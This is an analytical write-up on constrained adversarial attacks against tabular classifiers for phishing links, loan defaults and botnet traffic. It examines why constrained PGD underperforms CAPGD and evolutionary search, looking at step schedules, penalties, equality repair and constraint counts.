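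CAPGD starts with a step size of twice the budget, 1.0 in these tests. At each checkpoint, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the objective, or if the best objective value has not improved since then and the step size was not halved at that checkpoint. With 10 iterations, the published formula puts checkpoints at iterations 3, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. These are at most three steps apart, so one step that fails to raise the objective is enough to halve the step size. CAPGD returns the record with the highest objective value it found, while constrained PGD returns the record from its last step.

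CAPGD also uses momentum, adding three quarters of the new step to a quarter of the previous change. This damps the zigzag that a large penalty can produce, because consecutive steps in opposite directions partly cancel.

CAPGD repairs equalities after every iteration and maintains ranges, types and immutable features, but it doesn't repair inequalities or if-then rules. It also chooses the record with the best objective value without checking whether that record is valid. With the published penalty, a link that breaks an if-then rule scores at most 0.00001 lower than it would without the rule, so a tiny gain in loss is enough for CAPGD to choose an invalid link over a valid one.

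Simonetto and colleagues run the attack twice, once from the original record and once from a random point within the budget, to reduce the risk that it gets stuck early in a region where every record is invalid.

### How far ten steps can go

The published step schedule of constrained PGD suggests a simpler explanation for its failure. At iteration k the step size is

η(k) = ε · 10^−(1 + ⌊k / ⌊K/7⌋⌋)

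where ε is the budget, K is the number of iterations and the brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. The schedule divides the run into seven phases and makes the steps ten times smaller in each new phase. With K = 10, each phase lasts ⌊10/7⌋ = 1 iteration. The first step is therefore 0.1ε, the next 0.01ε, the next 0.001ε, and so on. If the attack divides the gradient by its length, each step covers exactly its step size. All ten together cover at most

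0.1ε + 0.01ε + 0.001ε + … ≈ 0.11ε

With the budget of 0.5, the attack can move a record at most about 0.056 from its original position, and nearly all of that movement happens in the first step. The projection therefore never changes the record, which stays well inside the budget.

CAPGD takes far longer steps than constrained PGD. If it halves the step at every checkpoint, its ten step sizes add up to about 5.5, or 11 times the budget. If it never halves the step, they add up to 10. These totals are between 98 and 180 times the total for constrained PGD. Momentum and projection shorten the distance CAPGD actually travels, but it can still cross the whole permitted region several times.

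Few adversarial examples lie within such a short distance. Simonetto and colleagues also tested CAA with a budget of 0.25, more than four times as far as constrained PGD can go, and accuracy was still 81.4% on STG and 69.7% on VIME. Accuracy was 58.0% and 49.5% with the standard budget of 0.5, and about 16% on both models with a budget of 1.

Rounding makes the limit stricter. All features run from 0 to 1, so a count that ranges from 0 to 10 must move by 0.1 to change by one. Under normalised steps, no feature can move by more than 0.056. If the attack rounds towards the original values, every count with a range of less than 18 returns to its original value. Rounding to the nearest whole number requires a move of only half a unit, but counts with a range of less than 9 and yes-or-no features still cannot change. The resulting link has only small changes to its continuous features and widest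 counts. It is likely to be valid and keep its label, which is the opposite of what happens when an attack breaks the constraints to raise the loss.

### Normalised steps, signs and raw gradients

This calculation depends on how the program uses the gradient. The update published in 2021 uses the gradient's sign, and the one published in 2024 uses the gradient itself. Neither is described as dividing the gradient by its length.

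| How the step uses the gradient | Total distance in 10 iterations | Largest change to one feature |
|---|---|---|
| Divided by its length | 0.11ε | 0.056 |
| Sign only, all 63 features changing | up to 0.88ε | 0.056 |
| Raw | 0.11ε × typical length of the gradient | 0.056 × largest slope |

With the sign of the gradient, every feature moves by the full step size. The combined change across 63 features is √63 ≈ 7.9 times as long as the change to one, so the attack could use most of its budget. But the limit on the change to each feature is the same as before, so the rounding problem remains. With the raw gradient, the attack would need an average gradient length of 9 to use the full budget, and confident networks tend to have short loss gradients under cross-entropy.

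Two clues suggest that CAPGD, at least, uses normalised steps. According to TabularBench's *Attacks*, the benchmark's attacks follow the structure of those in Torchattacks, a software library for attacks on image models. CAPGD's 10 iterations and 75% threshold are also that library's defaults for Auto-PGD. These clues don't establish how the 2024 experiments ran constrained PGD. Still, the step sizes of the two attacks differ by a factor of about 100 or more, with or without normalisation, as long as both use the gradient in the same way.

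Simonetto and colleagues may have put constrained PGD at a disadvantage by giving it 10 iterations. They wanted to give all the gradient attacks except LowProFool the same number, and 10 suits CAPGD, which starts with large steps. But 10 is close to constrained PGD's minimum of 7, because its step-size formula divides by ⌊K/7⌋, which is zero when the number of iterations K is smaller. With normalised steps, the attack needs about 63 iterations before its steps add up to the budget. With 1,000 iterations, the number used for the main loan results in 2021, each phase lasts 142 iterations and the steps add up to almost 16 times the budget. Too little total step length therefore cannot explain the earlier failures on loans and botnet traffic.

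### Removing one part at a time

Simonetto and colleagues tested their diagnosis with an ablation study, removing one part of CAPGD at a time and rerunning the attack. The table gives the robust accuracy for phishing links in per cent, averaged over repeated runs. If the accuracy is higher than in the CAPGD column, the removed part had been helping the attack.

| Network | CAPGD | No repair at each step | No start from original | No random start | No adaptive steps |
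|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 10.9 | 10.9 | 11.8 | 12.6 | 34.6 |
| RLN | 12.6 | 12.7 | 14.9 | 14.8 | 30.2 |
| VIME | 56.3 | 56.3 | 58.1 | 56.9 | 65.2 |
| STG | 72.6 | 72.6 | 73.4 | 73.0 | 75.3 |
| TabNet | 19.3 | 19.2 | 27.6 | 29.7 | 34.4 |

The repair makes no measurable difference, as one would expect, since it only rewrites equalities and the published examples of phishing relations are an inequality and an if-then rule. Dropping one of the two starting points weakens the attack by 0.4 to 2.3 points on four networks and by 8 to 10 points on TabNet.

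Adaptive steps matter most on every model. Removing them raises robust accuracy by 23.7 points on TabTransformer, 17.6 on RLN and 15.1 on TabNet, but by only 2.7 on STG, where CAPGD was already weakest.

Even so, CAPGD without adaptive steps is much stronger than constrained PGD. It lowers TabTransformer's accuracy to 34.6%, compared with 91.9% under constrained PGD. Across the five networks, CAPGD keeps between 71% and 87% of its advantage over constrained PGD when the adaptive steps are removed, so something else in CAPGD must account for most of the improvement.

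Simonetto and colleagues do not state which step sizes this variant uses. If it keeps CAPGD's initial step of 1.0 throughout, the result fits the distance argument well, because long steps would produce most of the improvement and shortening them at the right moments would add the rest. If it uses constrained PGD's schedule, the steps would again cover only about a tenth of the budget, and momentum would not extend them. Most of the improvement would then have to come from the random start or from keeping the best record. That seems less likely, but it is possible because the random start gives the attack a point far from the original before it takes any steps.

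The ablation leaves out momentum and the choice of the best record, so their contribution is unknown. A more direct test would run constrained PGD with larger steps and change nothing else. The 2024 study does not include this test or report a constraint rate for constrained PGD on this dataset. A high constraint rate with few misclassifications would confirm that the attack barely moves, while a low rate would suggest that the penalties may be at fault. The phishing results are poor evidence that penalties fail, since constrained PGD may never have moved far enough to test them.

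### Links that CAPGD misses

Penalties may still cause some of CAPGD's own failures. When Simonetto and colleagues ran the evolutionary search in CAA for 1,000 generations instead of 100, robust accuracy fell to 3.8% on TabTransformer, 9.1% on RLN, 28.5% on VIME, 43.7% on STG and 0.3% on TabNet. This is only 3.5 points below CAPGD alone on RLN, but 27.8 points below on VIME and 28.9 on STG, so on those two networks CAPGD misses valid adversarial versions of more than a quarter of the phishing links.

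More gradient steps strengthen the attack only slightly. With the search kept at 100 generations, increasing CAPGD from 10 to 100 iterations lowered robust accuracy under CAA from 49.5% to 46.3% on VIME. On STG, robust accuracy stayed at 58.0% at every iteration count from 5 to 100.

The search uses the same penalty functions, so rounding may explain part of the difference. Its mutations respect every constraint on a single feature, including the requirement that counts be whole numbers. If the search considers only whole counts, it never evaluates a link with a fraction of a slash. A link with an "http" and no slash has a penalty of 0.00001, which makes it invalid because the search requires a penalty of exactly zero. CAPGD can satisfy the same rule with a fraction of a slash, then violate it when the count is rounded.

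The search also has an advantage unrelated to constraints. It keeps many candidates at once and can jump between distant ones, whereas CAPGD follows the slope of the loss from two starting points and can end at a local maximum that the network still classifies correctly. Robust accuracy counts both invalid links and correctly classified ones as failed attacks, so the published results for VIME and STG cannot separate this explanation from the one based on constraints.

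## Credit scoring: the loan instalment equation

The phishing rules are inequalities and if-then statements, so a record can usually change a little without breaking them. The loan data, LCLD, also contains equalities, and almost any change to one feature breaks an equality unless another feature changes by exactly the right amount. One of them ties the monthly instalment I to the loan amount L, the monthly interest rate R and the term T in months:

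I = L · R · (1 + R)^T / ((1 + R)^T − 1)

Simonetto and colleagues have published three widely differing sets of results for constrained PGD on this data. The attack produced valid, misclassified loans for 9.85% of records in 2021, for most records on two of three networks in 2023, and for none in 2024. Rounding and repairing equalities probably explain part of this spread, and step sizes probably explain much of the rest.

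### A loan between two terms

Suppose a borrower asks for $10,000 at 1% a month, and the lender offers only 36-month and 60-month terms, with instalments of $332.14 and $222.44. Before the program rounds the term, the attack can move it through the values in between. If the classifier favours low instalments, the attack may reach a term of 45 months and an instalment of $277.05. These values satisfy the equation, so its penalty is zero.

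Rounding the term then breaks the equation. At 36 months the instalment should be $332.14, which is $55.09 more than the record shows. At 60 months it should be $222.44, which is $54.61 less. The 36-month version is impossible at any interest rate, because 36 payments of $277.05 come to $9,973.80, less than the amount borrowed.

The size of the error depends on the budget. When the term is scaled from 0 to 1, 45 months is 0.375 away from 36 months, which is within the 2024 budget of 0.5. The 2021 budget of 0.2 limits the term to 40.8 months, where the matching instalment is $299.70. Rounding the term back to 36 months then leaves an error of $32.

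A program can restore the equation by recomputing either the instalment or the loan amount:

| Term after rounding | Recomputed feature | Loan amount | Instalment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | instalment | $10,000 | $332.14 |
| 36 months | loan amount | $8,341 | $277.05 |
| 60 months | instalment | $10,000 | $222.44 |
| 60 months | loan amount | $12,455 | $277.05 |

Both 60-month loans lie outside the budget. The first row is the loan the borrower originally asked for, so this repair undoes the attack. The second row is a different valid loan that keeps the low instalment.

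The published repair always recomputes the instalment, which stands alone on one side of the equation. In their 2023 preprint, Simonetto and colleagues explain that they repair only equalities of this form, to avoid circular violations. For instance, changing the loan amount to satisfy the instalment equation could break another equality that contains the loan amount. They also state that their program rounds whole-number features towards their original values. If it rounds the term this way, the loan in this example returns to 36 months and the repair then restores the original instalment.

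The projection can also break the equation, because the equation is not linear. The midpoint between the 36-month loan and the 60-month loan has a 48-month term and a $277.29 instalment, but the formula gives $263.34 for 48 months. The 2021 update projects after the repair, so it can leave the instalment about $14 off.

### Slopes and units

The gradient of a penalty determines which features the attack changes to reduce a violation. For the 36-month loan, the calculated instalment rises by $0.033 for each extra dollar borrowed and falls by $7.67 for each extra month. Its slope with respect to the monthly interest rate, R, is $5,731 per unit, where one unit is 100% a month. The steepest slope is about 170,000 times the shallowest, mostly because the units differ.

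Scaling each feature to run from 0 to 1 removes most of this difference. The table uses assumed ranges of $40,000 for the loan amount, 2 percentage points for the monthly rate, 24 months for the term and $1,600 for the instalment.

| Feature | Slope in original units | Slope per full range, in dollars | Same slope as a share of the instalment's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | $0.033 per dollar | 1,329 | 0.83 |
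| Monthly rate | $57.31 per percentage point | 115 | 0.07 |
| Term | −$7.67 per month | −184 | −0.12 |
| Instalment (other side of the equation) | $1 per dollar | 1,600 | 1 |

An attack that follows the scaled gradient will correct a violation of the instalment equation mainly by changing the instalment and the loan amount. It will barely change the loan's term, even when changing it would do more to fool the classifier. If the interest rate is among the 19 features under the lender's control, the attack cannot change it at all.

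The strength of a penalty weight of 1 also depends on the penalty's unit. Simonetto and colleagues (2021) define the method for features scaled from 0 to 1, but the instalment formula fails on scaled values because a 36-month term would become 0, making the denominator, (1 + R)^0 − 1, zero. A program has to convert the features back to months and dollars before evaluating the formula, so the penalty is in dollars unless the program rescales it. Similarly, TabularBench's penalty for the term is in months.

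If the penalty is measured in dollars, a weight of 1 has the same effect as a weight of 1,600 on the scaled instalment. The loss is unlikely to be that steep, so the penalty would outweigh any gain from breaking the equation. But a penalty this strong makes the attack step back and forth across the values that satisfy the equation.

The published definitions include no tolerance, but lenders bill in whole cents. The formula gives $332.1431 for a loan whose recorded instalment would be $332.14. An exact check would reject nearly every real loan, so a working checker has to allow an error of at least half a cent. Even a tolerance of one cent is very strict for a gradient attack, because it allows an error of only about 30 cents in the loan amount, or about a thousandth of a month in the term.

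### Ratios with small denominators

Credit analysts often add a column for the loan amount divided by the borrower's annual income. Its penalty is the absolute difference between the column's value and that quotient. The slope of the quotient with respect to income is the loan amount divided by the square of the income, so it quadruples when income halves. The table shows the slopes for a $10,000 loan, with incomes up to $1 million and the same $40,000 loan range as before.

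| Annual income | Scaled income | Loan divided by income | Slope in scaled income | Slope in scaled loan amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −1 | 0.4 |
| $10,000 | 0.01 | 1 | −100 | 4 |
| $1,000 | 0.001 | 10 | −10,000 | 40 |

A few very high incomes set the top of the range, so most borrowers' scaled incomes are close to zero. Cutting an income from $100,000 to $1,000 moves the scaled value by only 0.099, which is within every budget used for loans. As the income falls, this penalty eventually outweighs the loss and every other penalty. If the attack then divides the gradient by its length, nearly the whole step changes the income.

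The slope is also a poor guide to the effect of a step. At an income of $10,000, it implies that another $10,000 would lower the ratio from 1 to 0, but the ratio actually falls to 0.5.

As with the limit on bytes per packet, a user can remove the division by multiplying both sides by income. The penalty's slope with respect to income is then the value of the ratio column, but the penalty is in dollars. A repair step avoids the problem because it overwrites the ratio column without using any slope.

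### Results in 2021

In their 2021 experiments, Simonetto and colleagues trained a small neural network with three hidden layers of 64, 32 and 16 neurons. They attacked 4,000 randomly chosen bad loans, with a budget of 0.2 and 1,000 iterations for the gradient attacks. All rates are percentages.

| Attack | Constraint rate | Misclassification rate | Joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.00 | 22.20 | 0.00 |
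| Constrained PGD | 61.68 | 22.03 | 9.85 |
| MoEvA2 | 100.00 | 99.90 | 97.48 |

The penalties and the repair raised the constraint rate from 0 to 61.68%, and the misclassification rate hardly changed.

Of the loans altered by constrained PGD, 61.68% were valid and the network misclassified 22.03%. If validity and misclassification were independent, about 13.6% of the loans, or about 544, would be both valid and misclassified, but only 394 were. The shortfall of 150 is nearly twelve standard deviations, too large to be due to chance. Of the misclassified loans, 45% were valid, compared with 66% of the rest.

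This suggests that the changes that fool the network also tend to break constraints. This may be because the loss has a small slope when the network is confident, so the penalties dominate and the loan stays valid but keeps its label. When the network is unsure, the loss has more influence and the attack breaks more constraints.

However, this conflict explains only a small part of the gap between constrained PGD and MoEvA2. The gradient attacks failed to fool the network on more than three quarters of the loans. Even if every misclassified loan had been valid, constrained PGD's joint rate would have been only 22.03%. Plain PGD, which has no penalties, got only 22.20% of the loans misclassified. MoEvA2 found valid, misclassified versions of 97.48% of the loans within the same budget.

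The 2021 study does not identify the reason. Poor step sizes, flat regions of the loss and rounding features after the attack could all contribute.

Running constrained PGD for more iterations raised its joint rate only slightly, from 8.88% with 500 iterations to 9.85% with 1,000 and 10.75% with 2,000. At 500 iterations, the steps in the published schedule already add up to about eight times the perturbation budget, so total step length did not limit the attack. MoEvA2 reached 95.45% with only 50 generations.

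A larger budget didn't help much either. Simonetto and colleagues tried budgets of up to 0.4. The joint rate of constrained PGD levelled off at a budget of 0.1, while that of MoEvA2 improved until 0.2. A larger budget can only add valid adversarial examples, so constrained PGD failed to find examples that exist for the loans MoEvA2 gained between 0.1 and 0.2.

A larger budget can make an attack weaker. When Simonetto and colleagues raised the budget of their combined attack, CAA, from 1 to 5 in 2024, robust accuracy on the loan data rose from 2.2% to 7.1% on TabTransformer and from 38.5% to 48.9% on STG. CAPGD's first step is proportional to the budget, so its steps may have become too long.

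A weak attack can also mislead developers who use it to test a defence. In 2021, Simonetto and colleagues retrained the loan network on adversarial examples:

| Network | Joint rate of constrained PGD | Joint rate of MoEvA2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.85 | 97.48 |
| Retrained on constrained PGD's examples | 8.78 | 94.90 |
| Retrained on MoEvA2's examples | 2.70 | 85.20 |

A developer who ran only constrained PGD on the last network would conclude that it is nearly safe, but the search still succeeds on 85.20% of the loans.

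### No successes in 2024

In 2024, Simonetto and colleagues tested constrained PGD on loan versions of the five phishing networks, again with a budget of 0.5 and 10 iterations. The table gives percentage accuracy on the loan data.

| Network | No attack | Constrained PGD | CAPGD | MoEvA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5 | 69.5 | 27.1 | 10.7 |
| RLN | 68.3 | 68.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| VIME | 67.0 | 67.0 | 2.6 | 24.1 |
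| STG | 66.4 | 66.4 | 55.5 | 55.4 |
| TabNet | 67.4 | 67.4 | 6.3 | 0.8 |

Constrained PGD did not lower any accuracy by even a tenth of a point. Even LowProFool lowered TabTransformer's accuracy by 0.3 points.

The experiment differs from the 2021 experiment in its networks, budget and number of iterations. The networks alone can't explain the failure, since CAPGD almost always succeeds on RLN and VIME. The larger budget should make the attack easier. The attack runs for a hundredth of the iterations, which limits it to a distance of about 0.056 under the published schedule.

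The 2023 preprint complicates this explanation because it reports the same budget, 10 iterations and step schedule as the 2024 paper, but very different results. The table shows accuracy before and after constrained PGD on the three networks in both papers.

| Network | Loans, 2023 | Loans, 2024 | Phishing, 2023 | Phishing, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 70.6 → 58.4 | 69.5 → 69.5 | 93.6 → 21.8 | 93.6 → 91.9 |
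| RLN | 68.1 → 1.9 | 68.3 → 68.3 | 94.4 → 21.7 | 94.4 → 92.8 |
| VIME | 66.6 → 13.7 | 67.0 → 67.0 | 92.5 → 54.7 | 92.5 → 90.7 |

The phishing networks have identical clean accuracy in both papers, so they are probably the same networks. The attack cannot have reduced RLN's phishing accuracy to 21.7% by moving links only 0.056, because in the preprint even CAA with a budget of 0.25 left that accuracy at 36.6%. So the 2023 program probably took longer steps than the printed schedule allows.

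Simonetto and colleagues also write in the preprint that their gradient attacks use Torchattacks' default parameters. The library's standard PGD has a constant step size, so the attacks may not have used the shrinking schedule. They also state that the attack divides the gradient by its length, which supports the distance calculation for the 2024 run.

The 2023 results support the view that short steps caused the failure on phishing links in 2024. With longer steps, the same penalties succeeded on about three quarters of the links against two of the three networks.

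### Why short steps may not be the whole explanation

Even with short steps, constrained PGD lowered accuracy on four of the five phishing networks in 2024. The RLN trained on loans is more fragile than any of those networks, since CAA with a budget of 0.25 reduces its accuracy to 0.0%. A small change should therefore have been enough to flip its predictions for some loans. Constrained PGD failed on all of them, which suggests that the altered loans were invalid.

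The equalities could explain this. The original loan satisfies all of them, so their penalties start at or near zero and don't reflect the direction in which the loss will push the record. The first step mostly follows the loss and breaks the equation. The next nine steps are much shorter and cannot undo the violation, so it remains unless a repair fixes it.

The 2024 paper is unclear about whether constrained PGD included a repair. Simonetto and colleagues show the repair operator in the formula for constrained PGD but describe it in the text as a new component of CAPGD. If constrained PGD ran without a repair, nearly every altered loan would have broken an equality constraint.

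These results fit this explanation. In 2024, constrained PGD had some success on the phishing and intensive-care data, where removing CAPGD's per-step repair makes no difference. It had no success on the loan data, where removing the repair makes a large difference. No gradient attack succeeded on the botnet data, so that dataset cannot help test the explanation.

The definition of success also changed between the two papers. The 2023 algorithm counts a record as a success if it is valid and misclassified, while the 2024 algorithm also checks that it is within the budget. Because the repair comes after the projection, it can push a loan over the budget, so some of the 2023 successes on loans may have exceeded it. This can't explain the phishing results, where the repair has little or nothing to change.

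### Valid loans that fool nobody

In the 2023 preprint, Simonetto and colleagues also measured how often the loans altered in attacks on TabTransformer satisfied each of nine LCLD relations. After constrained PGD, all five equalities held for 100% of the loans. The lowest rates were 96.0% for a rule made of inequalities joined by "and", and 99.0% for a single inequality. At least 95% of the altered loans therefore satisfied all nine relations.

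Despite this, constrained PGD succeeded on only 17.3% of the loans that TabTransformer classified correctly. After the attack, more than three quarters of these loans satisfied all nine relations but were still classified correctly. On this network, then, the attack failed mainly because it did not fool the classifier, rather than because it broke constraints.

Increasing the iterations from 10 to 100 lowered accuracy under constrained PGD only from 58.4% to 57.6%. The same increase lowered accuracy under the 2023 version of CAPGD from 47.7% to 19.3%. A larger budget of 1.0 did help constrained PGD, lowering accuracy to 40.6%, so the 2021 plateau is not a general property of the attack.

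In the same measurements, MoEvA2 satisfied two of the equalities only 31.7% and 8.2% of the time. It has no repair step, so it must either find values that satisfy them by chance or keep the original ones. These percentages probably cover all the candidates in the final population, because the search found a valid adversarial example for 79% of the loans.

### Repairing equalities at every step

The 2024 ablation study shows how much the repair contributes to CAPGD on the loan data. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent with one part of the attack removed at a time.

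| Network | CAPGD | No repair at each step | No start from original | No random start | No adaptive steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 27.1 | 38.3 | 38.0 | 38.0 | 44.4 |
| RLN | 0.2 | 5.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| VIME | 2.6 | 17.9 | 7.1 | 7.3 | 3.6 |
| STG | 55.5 | 59.4 | 58.0 | 56.5 | 59.7 |
| TabNet | 6.3 | 30.4 | 33.1 | 10.8 | 7.3 |

On RLN and VIME, the repair is the most important part of the attack. On TabNet, removing it raises robust accuracy from 6.3% to 30.4%, and only removing the starting point at the original record weakens the attack more. Adaptive steps matter most only on TabTransformer and STG, though they mattered most on every phishing network.

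CAPGD could not satisfy the instalment equation through penalties alone in 10 iterations. Even if it halves its step at every checkpoint, its last step is 0.031, or about $50 on an instalment range of $1,600. A checker would allow an error of a few cents at most. An exact repair removes the error whatever the step size.

The variant without per-step repair probably still repairs each loan once at the end, as TabularBench's version of CAPGD does by default. Otherwise it is unlikely to have lowered RLN's accuracy to 5.3%. The ablation therefore mainly compares repairing at every step with repairing once.

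A single repair at the end can undo the attack's work. If the attack has lowered the instalment to fool the classifier and left the amount, rate and term almost unchanged, the repair raises the instalment again. The classifier may then return to the correct answer when the attack has no steps left. An attack that repairs the loan at every step computes each gradient at a loan that satisfies the equation, so it can adjust to the repair's effect.

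Without per-step repair, CAPGD still kept 93% of its effect on accuracy for RLN, 76% for VIME, 74% for TabTransformer, 64% for STG and 61% for TabNet. During those runs, only the penalties kept the loans close to the equalities, and the loans stayed close enough that a single correction often left the misclassification intact.

CAPGD repairs the instalment at each step but treats it as a free feature when computing the gradient, so the gradient omits the loan amount's effect on the loss through the instalment. Suppose the loss rises by 2 for each unit of scaled instalment and does not depend directly on the loan amount. A gradient step then raises the instalment but not the amount, and the repair cancels the change. With the ranges above, a higher loan amount would raise the repaired instalment, and the loss would rise by 2 × 0.83 = 1.66 for each unit of scaled amount. Once the instalment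 has moved, the penalty partly compensates by pushing the amount up to match. An attack could account for the effect directly by replacing the instalment with its formula before computing the gradient, but the published version of CAPGD does not do this.

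## Botnet traffic: 360 constraints at once

The botnet data, CTU-13, has 360 relations between features, compared with about ten in the loan data. A record that breaks any one of the 360 is invalid. In the 2021 and 2024 experiments, neither constrained PGD nor CAPGD produced a single valid record that fooled a network.

The attack changes hundreds of features at once, and some penalties are thousands of times steeper than others. These two causes explain more of the failure than conflicts between the penalties, which Simonetto and colleagues blame. Some penalties do push the same features in opposite directions, but these conflicts alone cannot get the attack stuck.

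### Features for each port

Chernikova and Oprea built the features from logs of network connections. Each record summarises one minute of a computer's traffic, grouped by port, the number that identifies a service (such as 80 for web pages). They chose 17 common ports and put all other traffic in an eighteenth group. For each group, the record holds the total, minimum and maximum of the connections' bytes, packets and durations, and the number of connections of each type.

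The 756 features divide evenly into 18 groups of 42. The 432 features that an attacker can change average 24 per group, and the 360 relations average 20. So most of the relations are probably one set of about 20 rules, repeated for each group of ports.

The published descriptions give only two kinds of rule, a limit of 1,500 bytes per packet and a ban on removing connections. The feature definitions imply others. For example, the largest connection on a port cannot carry more bytes than the port's total.

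Real traffic may not always obey these rules. In Chernikova and Oprea's training data, the largest byte count is 2,091,734,081 and the largest packet count is 405,463. If both figures cover the same records, the record with the most bytes averaged at least about 5,159 bytes per packet, more than three times the limit. In that case, either the log is wrong or the rule is too strict.

### Results in 2021

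Simonetto and colleagues used a budget of 4 to attack the 389 botnet records in their test data that a small neural network had recognised. All rates are percentages.

| Attack | Constraint rate | Misclassification rate | Joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.00 | 100.00 | 0.00 |
| Constrained PGD | 0.00 | 17.57 | 0.00 |
| MoEvA2, 1,000 generations | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |

The penalties cut the attack's misclassification rate by 82 percentage points and produced no valid records. On the loan data, they had at least raised the constraint satisfaction rate.

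Constrained PGD starts from the original record, which is valid, but it left the valid region on every record and never returned. The joint rate was zero after 500, 1,000 and 2,000 iterations, and budgets from 0.5 to 8 gave similar results.

MoEvA2's joint rate rose from 12.92% after 100 generations to 99.48% after 500 and 100% after 1,000. In a trial with 100 generations, the network's confidence in the correct class was falling steadily but had not yet reached the threshold.

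### Penalties that cancel

Simonetto and colleagues argue that the gradients of the 360 penalty terms point in different or even opposite directions. They note that other researchers have seen such conflicts in multi-label and multi-task models. They infer the conflict here from the attack's failure and did not measure the gradients.

Two rules are enough to produce such a conflict. Let t be the total bytes sent through a port, s the bytes in its largest connection and p the number of packets. The rules s ≤ t and t ≤ 1,500p give the penalty

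max(0, s − t) + max(0, t − 1500p)

Suppose the attack has reached s = 5,000, t = 4,000 and p = 2. These values break both rules by 1,000 bytes each. Raising t by one byte reduces the penalty on the left by 1 and increases the penalty on the right by 1. The two penalties sum to 2,000 for every t between 3,000 and 5,000, so in that range only the loss moves t.

The cancellation affects only one feature. The penalties still have slopes in s and p, so the attack can satisfy both rules by adding a packet, which raises the limit to 4,500 bytes, and then moving s and t to 4,500.

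With any number of linear relations, the gradient of the summed penalties cannot be zero in every feature while the record is invalid. Each penalty is convex, so their sum is too, and the sum is zero at the original record. A convex function cannot rise on the way to its minimum, so the sum falls all along the straight line from an invalid record back to the original. The limit on packet size is a ratio, but the argument still applies, because the ratio of two quantities that change at constant rates only rises or only falls.

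Conflicts between penalties can still slow the attack. In the example, the ratio form also changes which penalty has the larger effect on t. The slope of t / p with respect to t is 1/p, or 0.5 for two packets and 0.01 for a hundred. The penalty for s ≤ t pushes t upwards with a slope of 1, so t rises even though the packets are already too large.

### One loss against many penalties

The loss is a single term, but there can be hundreds of penalty terms. Suppose each broken relation has the form a ≤ b and shares no features with the others. Its penalty has a slope of magnitude 1 in each of its two features, so its gradient has length √2. The penalty gradients for k broken relations together have length √(2k). The table shows how far a step goes in the direction of the loss gradient when that gradient has length 1 and is perpendicular to the penalty gradients.

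| Broken relations | Length of the penalty gradient | Share of the step that follows the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 58% |
| 10 | 4.5 | 22% |
| 100 | 14.1 | 7% |
| 360 | 26.8 | 4% |

The imbalance is larger when relations share a feature. If 20 broken relations all require a lower byte total, their penalties push it down with a combined slope of 20. When the network assigns 99% probability to its answer, cross-entropy multiplies the log-odds slope by 0.01, so even a log-odds slope of 5 contributes only 0.05.

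This would explain why the misclassification rate fell from 100% to 17.57%. Averaging the penalties instead of adding them would restore the balance, but each relation would then have a weight of 1/360, or about 0.003. The exact penalty theorem requires each weight to exceed that relation's Lagrange multiplier, however many other relations there are. With weights this small, the attack would raise its objective by breaking almost any relation that limits the loss.

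The features' units create a second imbalance, this time between penalties. As with the loan instalment, a program has to check these rules in the original units, while the attack takes its steps in scaled features. With Chernikova and Oprea's maxima as the ranges, the slope per scaled unit is about 2.1 billion for a broken rule about bytes and 405,463 for a broken rule about packets. Unless the program rescales the penalties, an attack that divides the gradient by its length will move the byte features about 5,000 times as far as the packet features. Rules that involve only packets then hardly improve until every byte rule holds.

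The update published in 2021 takes only the sign of the gradient, which removes this imbalance but moves every feature by the same share of its range. If bytes and packets both rise by 1% of their ranges, the port gains about 20.9 million bytes and 4,055 packets, or 5,159 bytes for each new packet. A step that raises both features therefore breaks the limit on packet size on a port with little traffic, whatever the step size.

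### Removing the conflict from the gradients

Researchers in multi-task learning face a similar problem because they train one network on several tasks, each with its own loss. They often test whether two gradients conflict by computing the cosine of the angle between them, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions, and a negative value counts as a conflict.

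Tianhe Yu and colleagues introduced PCGrad in 2020. When the cosine between two gradients is negative, PCGrad removes from each gradient the part that points against the other, then adds the results.

PCGrad would not help with the two byte rules. Counting packets in units of 1,500 bytes makes every slope 1. In the order s, t, p, the rule s ≤ t then pushes the record in the direction (−1, 1, 0), and the packet limit pushes it in the direction (0, −1, 1). These gradients conflict, with a cosine of −0.5. PCGrad turns them into (−1, 0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5, 1), which add up to (−1.5, 0, 1.5). The plain sum, (−1, 0, 1), has the same direction. PCGrad also leaves the direction of the sum unchanged for any other two conflicting gradients of equal length, so an attack that normalises its steps or takes their signs would make the same move with or without it.

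PCGrad does make a difference when it is applied to the loss and a penalty. In the earlier example, the loss is 3u − v, the rule is u ≤ v and the penalty weight is 5. At an invalid point, the loss gradient is (3, −1) and the penalty pushes in the direction (−5, 5).

| | Plain sum | PCGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the step | (−2, 4) | (2, 4) |
| Share of the step along the boundary u = v | 32% | 95% |
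| Reduction in u − v, in step lengths | 1.34 | 0.45 |
| Share of positions that are valid | about half | about a quarter |

With PCGrad, the record moves along the boundary much faster but takes about three steps instead of one to undo a violation. An attack that kept its best valid record could benefit from PCGrad, but constrained PGD returns the record from its last step, so with PCGrad it would return an invalid record more often. CAPGD uses the plain sum.

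### Hundreds of chances to fail

Even without conflict, 360 relations are hard to satisfy together. The table shows the chance that a record satisfies every relation in a dataset if each holds independently with the same probability.

| Chance for one relation | Loans (10) | Phishing (14) | Intensive care (30) | Botnet (360) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59.9% | 48.8% | 21.5% | 0.000001% |
| 99% | 90.4% | 86.9% | 74.0% | 2.7% |
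| 99.9% | 99.0% | 98.6% | 97.0% | 69.8% |

Relations on the same port share features and tend to fail together, so valid records should be somewhat more common than they would be if relations failed independently. The measured constraint rate was 0% on 389 records. A true rate above about 0.8% would almost certainly have produced at least one valid record. If relations were independent, a rate of 0.8% would mean that each one holds 98.7% of the time. An attack whose records broke only five of the 360 relations on average could therefore still have a measured constraint rate of 0%.

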